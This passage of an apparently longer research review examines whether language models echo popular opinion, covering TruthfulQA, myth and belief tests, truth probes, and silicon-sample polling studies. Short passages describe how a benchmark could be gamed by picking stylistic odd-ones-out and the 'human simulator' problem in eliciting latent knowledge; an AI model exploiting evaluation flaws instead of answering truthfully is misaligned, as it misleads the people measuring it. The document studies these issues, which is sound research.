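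The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that when many people have written about a question and most of the text resembling the prompt gives the same answer, pretraining pushes the model towards that answer, whether or not it is true. Later training or retrieval may push the model towards a different one. Because the majority is of texts, which developers have filtered and reweighted, it is closer to published opinion than to public opinion.

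The wording of the prompt in the senator study therefore matters. Wu and colleagues mentioned voting records, in effect trying to select the text that ChatGPT's answer would draw on. But a table of roll-call votes contains no sentence calling Mitch McConnell more conservative than Mike Lee. Such sentences come mostly from people who write about politics, and mentioning voting records may simply lead ChatGPT to draw on what those people have written about the senators' votes.

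## Whether models repeat popular errors

Pretraining pushes a language model towards the answer that most of the relevant text gives, so the Zeitgeist claim is easiest to test on questions where a popular answer is false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from such questions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn misconceptions from text. Recent models do far better, even though they too learned mostly from human writing.

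### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, it replied that global warming is a hoax. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability given the training text. Other errors have a different cause. GPT-3 also gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, which isn't a mistake people commonly write down. A model that fitted its training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors and more imitative falsehoods.

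To make the questions hard, Lin and colleagues wrote ones that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them first. They judged the replies themselves and counted a reply as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so even "No comment" passed.

The largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the best result of any model in the main study. The human score was 94%, but it came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. Lin and colleagues didn't survey how many people hold each misconception, so the 94% doesn't estimate public opinion, and the test can't show whether GPT-3 repeated misconceptions more often than the average adult does.

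With the default prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 gave truthful answers less often. The table also shows the share of answers that were informative, meaning potentially relevant to the question.

| Parameters in GPT-3 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

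Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The first reply is true but useless, and the last column of the table suggests that many of the small model's truthful replies were like it. Larger versions mostly gave false replies where smaller ones gave empty ones. The share of replies that were both truthful and informative was low at every size and, if anything, slightly higher for the larger versions. Empty replies can't explain all of the decline, because the larger versions also did worse on a multiple-choice form of the test, where models chose between written answers and none clearly beat random guessing.

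Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-J and its smaller relatives, from 44% at 125 million parameters to 27% at 6 billion. These models were not used to choose the questions, which suggests that the decline did not come from selecting questions the largest GPT-3 got wrong. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia or common sense, and larger models did better on these versions. The misconceptions, rather than the way the questions were worded, therefore probably caused the decline.

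### Later scores

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These did better, but the gains from size were small. A straight-line projection gave an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters a multiple-choice score of only 48%. Lin and colleagues expected progress to be faster than that, and it was. In January 2025, Lin, Chua and Evans judged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a simplified version of the benchmark, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The most capable models now often scored highest. Even base models, which have only been pretrained, seemed to improve with size.

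The improvement in base models suggests that a better fit to text need not mean more popular errors. Larger models may be better at recognising which kind of text a question calls for, and the web may contain more articles debunking these misconceptions than it did in 2021. The questions have also been online since then, so newer training text may include them along with the answers. Post-training is still needed. Lin, Chua and Evans found that base models scored substantially below chat models of similar general ability, and they credit post-training with much of the difference.

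A good score on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence that a model tracks the truth than it seems, because every question has a published source that supports the correct answer. For the question about knuckle-cracking, that source is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. A model could pass the whole test by following reference works over forum posts. TruthfulQA can therefore distinguish popular belief from what reference works contain, but not expert consensus from truth.

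Later TruthfulQA scores can't be compared with GPT-3's 58% to measure progress, because researchers use several versions of the test and score them differently. *HalluLens* (2025) reports about 60% for GPT-4 on the original multiple-choice version. Wizwand's results page, *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA*, listed 81.9 for Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in May 2026. On a similar list, LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA*, the top score is 77.5%, from an older Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE.

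In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. Lin, Chua and Evans introduced the two-answer version in response. They doubt that models had exploited the flaw much, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version, where there is no odd one out.

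The two-answer version has a similar problem. *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 audit, trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of each answer's style, such as its length and how much it hedges. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, as one would expect when the right reply is so often "No". Removing the most stylistically lopsided pairs left 476 of the 790 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen models kept nearly the same ranking on the smaller set. The test therefore still seems useful for ranking models by how many misconceptions they repeat, but much less useful for estimating the number.

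### Fifty myths about psychology

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) compares models with people, which TruthfulQA does not. Koopman and Zuccon asked four models whether each of 50 myths from a book on popular psychology, such as that handwriting reveals our personality, was true or false. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The two human comparison groups, from an earlier study of psychology students, accepted 63% and 51%. If the models had simply reproduced these groups' beliefs, each would have accepted at least twice as many myths.

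The design probably overstates the models' accuracy. All 50 statements count as false, so a model that answered "False" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the myths are also debatable, such as the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, and answering "True" to these may reflect a serious body of opinion. Koopman and Zuccon point out that the training text may contain more refutations of these myths than endorsements. In that case, the models were following published opinion, which was more accurate than public opinion on these topics.

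Some models also accepted more myths when the prompt argued for them. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a short passage supporting each myth, then gave the models these passages to use in answering. Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 51% and Llama 3.3's from 22% to 65%, although Llama 4's stayed low, at 4%. When the passages argued against the myths, three of the four models accepted none. A single figure for how often a model repeats myths therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

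### Questions about what someone believes

Researchers who want to measure prevailing belief need a model to report a belief as a belief even when it is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether models can distinguish what people believe from what is true, and the team published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They started with 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, half of them true and half altered to make them false, and turned these into 13,000 questions. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether he or she holds it, so the right answer is always yes.

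When asked about a belief the user had stated, GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. For DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. The models tended to correct the false belief instead of answering the question. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

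The models gave a fact when the question was about a belief, which is the opposite of the error that the Zeitgeist claim predicts. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since May 2024 judged about 91% of plain statements correctly, whether true or false. A political scientist who asks which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal could therefore get an answer about which one actually is more liberal instead.

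The danger is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Dolan reports that newer models correctly attributed false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was someone called James or Mary, compared with 62.6% when it was the user. Political scientists ask about other people's beliefs, so the higher figure is more relevant to them. But the prompt states what James believes, and the model only has to repeat it. The tests don't measure whether a model knows what voters believe about an agency. The false sentences are also altered facts rather than popular misconceptions, so the results don't show how models handle widely shared errors.

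Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, attribute the failure to confusion about the task. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same kind of question with different verbs. Accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt". In about 43% of a sample of the reasoning written before answering, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in only 25% of these cases, compared with 76% of the rest.

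Nguyen and Salim then added one instruction forbidding fact-checking. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, while an instruction requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could mostly do the task once the prompt made it clear. Anyone measuring perceptions can also tell the model to ignore whether the perception is accurate, though Nguyen and Salim tested their instruction only on beliefs that users stated about themselves.

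### How a model can be right where most text is wrong

Models learn from text full of mistakes, and yet the newer ones repeat fewer of those mistakes than many people do. One explanation is that independent errors cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem about this for juries. Suppose 11 sources each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right is

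P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right. The sum is about 0.75, so the majority is right more often than any one source. With 101 such sources, it would be right about 98% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that when each source is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even less reliable. If each of 11 independent sources is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more such sources lowers that figure. The theorem also depends on independence. If ten of the sources copied the eleventh, the majority would be right exactly as often as that one source, and more copies wouldn't change this. Both problems are usually present with a popular misconception, since most people who write about the subject may have it wrong and many of them got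 it from one another.

A model can still learn the truth from text that is mostly wrong if there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer can be the most common one. Imagine that 40% of passages give the right date for a battle, while the other 60% divide evenly between six wrong dates. The right date then appears four times as often as any other, so a model that learned these frequencies and always gave its most likely answer would always be right. This fits Krestnikov's finding that small models favoured correct solutions over random errors but not over errors that followed a single false rule.

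Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the records. They also proved that sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely move, can make this possible. Players who blunder in the same position often choose different bad moves, so the model can avoid most blunders by playing the most common move. But if the players had all learned the same unsound opening, the model would have learned it too.

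Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising". They separate it from "skill selection", where a model draws on whichever source is good at the question, and "skill generalisation", where it goes beyond what any one source contains. Selection matters most for popular errors, because it doesn't need the majority to be right. A model that answers a medical question as a textbook would can be right even when a thousand forum posts disagree.

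Evans (2024) suggests in *How do LLMs give truthful answers* that a model answering without written reasoning usually takes something close to a weighted vote of many human answers, rather than weighing the evidence. Answers get more weight if they fit the context or come from the kinds of source that post-training has favoured. If nine posts repeat a myth and one encyclopaedia entry refutes it, the model gives the refutation as long as the entry has more than nine times the weight of a post. Evans calls this account speculative and accepts that such a vote will usually fail where nearly everyone shares the same bias. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, a 2022 paper that also treats models as aggregating judgments, cites an experiment on artificial facts in which what a model learned depended strongly on how often each fact appeared.

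The early TruthfulQA results are weak evidence of selection, because changing the prompt mainly made the largest GPT-3 noncommittal. The share of its replies that were truthful rose from 20% to 58%, but the share that were informative fell from 98% to 63%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

### Looking for truth inside a model

A model may also contain information about a statement's truth that its answers don't reveal. To look for it, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict from them whether the statement is true. If a probe classified a popular myth as false while the model's answer repeated it, the Zeitgeist claim would describe the answer but not all the information in the model's activations.

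It is hard to tell whether the probe detects truth or what people would believe. Researchers usually train it on statements that people have labelled true or false, and people label as true whatever they believe, so either kind of probe would fit the labels equally well. The two would give different results only on statements that the labellers would get wrong, which are the ones that matter. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they imagined training a system to report what a model has inferred. They called the unwanted solution a human simulator because it gives the answer that a person would give.

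Collin Burns and colleagues designed a method called contrast-consistent search to work without labels. It looks for a feature of a model's activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as the truth would. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can also meet this condition. A columnist who believes that crime is rising will reject the claim that it isn't, so her opinions are consistent even if she is wrong. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, methods of this kind picked up the most prominent feature, which was sometimes something other than knowledge. They expect future label-free methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

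Labelled data can also mislead in a cruder way, through the style of the answers. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looked for truth in a model's individual neurons, used the two-answer version of TruthfulQA to avoid the flaw TurnTrout had found. But that version has the stylistic differences between true and false answers that *Judging by the Cover* measured. That audit trained a classifier built on Llama 3.2 on all the pairs, and the classifier learned how true answers in the benchmark tend to sound. On new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one, its accuracy was 26.7%, well below chance. Training on the cleaned pairs raised accuracy to 45%, still no better than guessing.

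A better test would train a probe on simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, and then test it on popular myths. If the probe classified the myths as false, it wouldn't be detecting what the average person believes, but it could still be detecting what a science journalist believes.

### Looking things up and checking answers

Retrieval lets a model look up facts that its training text lacked or got wrong. In a Google benchmark described in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8% on factual questions answered without a search tool and 77.7% on a different set answered with one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Because the questions differed, the gap is only a rough guide to how much searching helps.

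Retrieval shifts the source of errors from the training text to the documents the search returns. When Koopman and Zuccon gave each model the top result from a collection of ordinary web pages, Llama 4 accepted none of the 50 myths, but Gemini accepted 10%, up from 8%. They suspect searching scientific papers or social media would have given quite different results. Deliberately misleading documents are worse. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's average score for accepting false claims more than doubled after three rounds of deceptive evidence, from 1.26 to 2.86 on the easiest items and from 1.72 to 3.91 on the hardest.

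Training on tasks with checkable answers changes what the model is aiming at. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its text, popular errors included. Suppose instead that a program compares each answer with the correct solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If r is the probability that the model answers correctly, its average reward is

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r

The expected reward is highest when r, the probability that the model answers correctly, is 1, no matter how many passages in the training text had the wrong answer. Those passages still affect the value of r when training starts. If r is almost zero, the model produces hardly any correct answers for training to reward. If a developer's answer key contains a popular error, training will teach the model to repeat the error more reliably.

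### Two results that experts did not expect

A refined version of the Zeitgeist claim could still be true despite all of this, because selection, retrieval and answer keys might only replace the public's beliefs with those of experts. The strongest counterexamples are therefore cases where an AI system established something most experts had not expected. Two of these occurred in the autumn of 2026.

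The first concerns the multiplication of two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, that means about 5.6 million steps for n = 1,000, compared with a billion for the school method and one million if the exponent were 2. Andreas Maier explained in an article that month that OpenAI had published the faster method in October, that outside researchers had since re-proved it, and that the new paper added the proof that no method can do better.

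The other concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions, each involving three of n variables. The task is to determine whether some way of setting the variables to true or false satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method needs exponentially many steps in the hardest cases, at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists assumed this in many proofs that other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, for which a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

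A defender of the claim could reply that these were only hunches, since every specialist knew that both questions were open. That is true, but before anyone has a proof, prevailing expert belief consists of such hunches. The more serious reply is that nobody got these results by asking a chatbot for the answer. If asked in 2025 for the exponent of matrix multiplication, a chatbot should have said that nobody knew and that many researchers expected 2. The proofs refute the view that models can only repeat what people already think, but they don't show that a model's quick answer to an ordinary question is independent of what people think.

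Both results could be checked by computer, unlike answers to opinion questions. The proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and a step passes or fails regardless of how many people believe the conclusion. A model can copy a false sentence from a textbook, but if the exponent had been 2, Lean would have rejected every attempted proof that it was 9/4. Checking also lets a system make thousands of bad attempts without making the final answer less reliable, because only an attempt that passes counts.

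In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, we can infer little from progress in mathematics about whether a model's political judgments have moved away from prevailing belief. Some political questions are verifiable, though. Budget tables show what share of US spending goes to foreign aid, and a developer could use them to reward correct answers. The developer couldn't check in the same way whether Mitch McConnell is more conservative than Mike Lee, at least until people agree on what "conservative" means.

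## Whether model answers match opinion polls

Researchers can check a model's answers against published poll results, such as the share of Americans who said they liked Kamala Harris. They have no such figure for whether Mitch McConnell is more conservative than Mike Lee. If language models track public opinion, their answers should be close to the poll results and change when those results change. Researchers have made this comparison many times since 2023. Models match the polls well on a few questions that pollsters ask constantly, and much worse on most others.

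The results depend a good deal on whether the researcher asks the model to give its own answer to a survey question, answer as a particular person, or estimate what percentage of people would choose each option.

### A daily test during the 2024 election

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used answers that Cen and others had collected from about a dozen systems almost every day of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompts asked the systems to predict how voters would answer exit-poll questions, including whether their opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were favourable or unfavourable. Parikh and colleagues averaged the predictions of nine configurations, some of them the same model with and without internet access. They compared the averages with five polls that Ipsos, ABC News, Quinnipiac University, Gallup and CNN conducted between July and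 October.

All nine configurations overpredicted Harris's favourability. The polls found Americans almost evenly split about her, but the median prediction was about 60% favourable, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%. Individual replies could still predict more unfavourable than favourable views, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 23 September, with 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable.

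The predictions for Trump were closer to the polls and to one another, and the highest and lowest averages were only about ten points apart. They were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup figures but above the other three, including ABC's by 10 to 15 points. Quinnipiac polled likely voters and ABC polled all adults, on the same five days in August. The polls therefore differed from one another on Trump by at least as much as the predictions differed from the polls, so his results aren't much evidence against the models.

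Configurations with internet search changed their predictions more often but still overpredicted Harris. The two most accurate predictions for Harris came from Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access and GPT-3.5 Turbo without it. The offline version of Gemini refused to answer, so the effect of searching on its accuracy is unknown.

Daily questioning is also a weaker test of whether models track opinion than it seems. A model without a search tool can't follow changes in opinion from July to October, however often it is questioned. GPT-4o gave the same prediction for Trump throughout. Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its prediction for him almost every day, which is probably much more often than Americans change their minds about a politician they have known for years.

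Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of Trump coverage to learn from, whereas Harris became a candidate only in the summer of 2024. That could explain why the models disagreed more about her, but not why they all erred in the same direction. Out-of-date polls can't easily explain that shared error either, since Harris's ratings as vice-president in 2023 were generally worse than in the autumn of 2024.

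The most obvious weakness in the design is that the models were asked to predict the opinions of people who would vote in November, while the polls sampled adults, registered voters or likely voters up to three months earlier. For Trump, whether the models were too high or too low depends on which poll is used. But the mismatch can't explain a prediction that over 80% of voters would view Harris favourably, because she won only about 48% of the vote.

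Refusals are another problem. GPT-4 and the offline Gemini gave no usable answers about either candidate, and Claude 3 Haiku answered about Trump but not Harris. If the models that answered are more overconfident than those that refused, the study overstates how badly models in general would do. The study is good evidence that the tested models' answers, when prompted in this simple way, did not match public opinion of Harris. But all of those models date from 2024 or earlier, so later ones need separate tests.

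### Models in the role of respondents

Most researchers in this field build a silicon sample rather than asking the model for a prediction. A silicon sample is a set of answers that a model gives in the role of survey respondents, used in place of answers from people. The method is attractive because few Americans now answer pollsters' calls.

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues took participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each person's race, age, party and other traits into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then continued the backstory, for instance by naming a presidential candidate. Within broad groups, such as the supporters of one party, its answers agreed well with the real participants' answers.

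In the same year, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues) compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in Pew Research Center surveys. There were substantial mismatches, and older adults, Mormons and widowed people were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues then asked whether silicon samples were good enough for statistical work. ChatGPT's answers were close to the survey's on average but varied less, and the links between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong, sometimes with the opposite sign. A researcher could get the right national average and still conclude that education makes people warmer towards a group when the real data show the reverse. The results also shifted as OpenAI updated the model. In *Inference,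 Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin complain that later work has mostly cited the study for the averages that matched.

### Too little disagreement

People who share a sex, race, education and religion still disagree about abortion. To see whether models reproduce that disagreement, Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, described 395 groups of Americans by those four traits. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, rather than collecting replies one at a time. The table shows the share of the 395 groups for which the model gave a single option a probability above 95%.

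| | Abortion | Unauthorised immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Almost 100% |

The figures for people are probably too high. About 6,500 respondents were spread over 395 groups, an average of 16 per group, and a group with one member is always unanimous. The true gap between people and models is therefore likely wider than the table shows. The smallest Llama model gave more varied answers than the others but was also the least accurate on abortion.

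Always choosing the likeliest answer would narrow the range further, but it can't be the cause here, because Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the software had chosen anything. They suspect that training rewards models for matching as many people as possible. Suppose a share p of a group holds one of two views, and the model gives that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member of the group is

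r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The slope of r with respect to q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is more than a half. A model therefore matches the most people by giving the majority view every time, even if the majority is 51%.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't describe pretraining, which rewards a model for reproducing the split. The explanation fits post-training better, since human raters reward the replies most of them prefer. All four models had gone through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

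"Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases such as "they say". Li and colleagues think that a model given a persona answers with what a member of that group is supposed to think, rather than as an individual drawn from the group. Their best evidence is that the model's answers for subgroups don't combine to match its answer for the whole group. In a real survey, women's opinion is the weighted sum of the opinions of Catholic women, Jewish women, women with no religion and every other group of women. When the prompt mentioned only a person's sex, GPT-4 mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompt mentioned sex and three other traits, and the researchers combined the subgroups' answers, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's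 life is in danger. These answers don't seem to come from one simulated public.

Asking a model to estimate percentages recovers much of the variety lost when it role-plays respondents. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. GPT-4o-mini answered each question twenty times as a member of each group, and separately estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The estimates were closer to the real distribution than the role-played answers in 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The role-played answers varied too little and were often the same all twenty times. The estimates were slightly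 too spread out, but this error was about a tenth as large.

*Inferring the Public Mind* found the same with other models and surveys. Estimates for society as a whole were more accurate than the average of many simulated individuals, and GPT-4's error on four Pew polls was between 4% and 9%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both leaned towards Democrats' views, though the newest models in the study leaned less.

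So models contain information about how other people's opinions are distributed, but they lose much of it when they have to answer as one person. They could have picked up this information from articles reporting polls. The 2022 Cooperative Election Study came out seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training text ended, so that text may have included summaries of its results. Even so, the estimates missed a group's mean answer by an average of 14.7% of the distance between the lowest and highest options, and by more for conservatives.

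### Errors inside groups

A model can match a national average even when it is wrong about particular groups, because the errors can cancel out. Shor and colleagues gave a large set of models the profiles of more than 17,000 respondents to a 2021 survey and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own on 30 policy questions. The best models gave a respondent's actual answer about 72% of the time. Always guessing the majority view can also score well, and the best models made about a third fewer errors than that strategy.

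The median error in estimating national support for a policy ranged from about 6.5 points for the best models to more than 20 for the worst, and every model missed at least one of the thirty policies by more than 25 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the draft covers in most detail, had an average error of 10 points for the whole sample, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Shor and colleagues think the models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes. If a model makes Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative, much of the error cancels out in the combined estimate.

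Companies that sell silicon samples often recommend them for surveying people who are hard to reach. Shor and colleagues counter that models fail for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures are mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans. However, it correctly picked the majority's side on only half the policies for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The evidence for their claim is thin because it comes from one old model and a sample with only 121 Black Republicans.

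Shor and colleagues also shuffled the order in which the prompt listed a respondent's traits, keeping the wording and the facts the same. Over 100 random orders, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Its most stable estimate, for increasing border patrols, ranged from 32% to 38%. Question order also affects human respondents' answers, but a person's view of abortion doesn't depend on whether the pollster recorded their age or race first. Shor and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is unclear whether newer models are equally sensitive.

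Results from outside the United States are less discouraging, but only on some questions. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, simulated the 1,482 people whom a Chilean research centre had interviewed face to face in 2024. They put sixteen questions to four models, using two versions of each profile, for a total of 189,696 simulated respondents. The models were more than 90% accurate on some questions about trust in institutions. They were much less accurate on whether the economy would improve and whether democracy is always preferable to authoritarian rule.

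High accuracy on trust may not mean much, however. If 90% of Chileans had little or no confidence in political parties, a model that gave that answer for every simulated person would be 90% accurate without distinguishing people who trust parties from those who don't. Accuracy was highest for trust in political parties and also high for trust in Congress, two topics on which opinion is likely to be lopsided. González-Bustamante and colleagues measured accuracy person by person and say that the distributions still need to be compared.

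### The questions models get right

The most elaborate recent attempt at a silicon sample comes from Verasight, a polling company that would lose business if silicon samples worked. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) say in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that they tried to build the strongest version they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability that each simulated person would choose each answer to 16 questions. The table shows the average error for nine of those questions, in percentage points.

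| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance as president? | 2.1 |
| Should immigration be easier for high-skilled workers? | 4.1 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should the US adopt single-payer health care? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should the US deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
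| How should Congress trade off taxes, spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike on Venezuela? | 12.8 |

On the first two questions, the simulated poll's error was only slightly larger than a second real poll of 1,000 people would have had. That is impressive, but each simulated person came with a party, an ideology and a past vote that the company had estimated from real interviews. According to Morris and colleagues, those traits account for over 95% of the variation in both answers. GPT-5.4 had to infer little more than that Republicans approve of Trump, and pollsters have published thousands of results on that question.

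The simulation, built on GPT-5.4, had less relevant information for other questions. The strike on Venezuela happened after the model's training text ended, and party affiliation poorly predicts whether someone has heard of it. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so sample size was not the problem. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse because the simulated people all moved towards the national figures in the briefing. An earlier version built on GPT-5.2 had an average error of 14.5 points on 52 questions about health, education, technology, politics and everyday life.

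Errors were larger by party than nationally, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The Verasight team found that GPT-5.4 made both parties too moderate and pulled them towards an even split, whereas Shor and colleagues found that models exaggerated the parties. The difference may come from how they asked. A model that must pick one answer for a Republican will nearly always pick the typical Republican one, while a model that spreads probabilities over the options can easily leave too much on the unlikely ones. Anyone studying how far apart the parties are would underestimate the gap with Verasight's method and overestimate it with Shor and colleagues'.

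### Whether developers set the answer

If models' answers don't match public opinion, it may be because the companies that build them have shaped their political answers. On this view, an answer about gun control reflects the raters a company hired and the guidelines it gave them, and has little to do with what the public believes.

The best evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of which covers 43 models. The models answered 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study in the role of a US voter. The paper placed models and real voters on the same scale, from Democratic to Republican. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and several were more liberal than the average self-identified strong Democrat.

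The comparison group makes a large difference. The models also voted on 1,221 bills in the role of a member of Congress, and they mostly fell between the two parties on the main left-right dimension. Their moderate average hides strong positions on particular issues, as it does for many real voters. One model was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

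To find out which stage of training produces the lean, Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged about −3.1. Before tuning, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored within a point of voters who lean to neither party, and Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.7. After tuning, all three scored about −2.75, a shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama.

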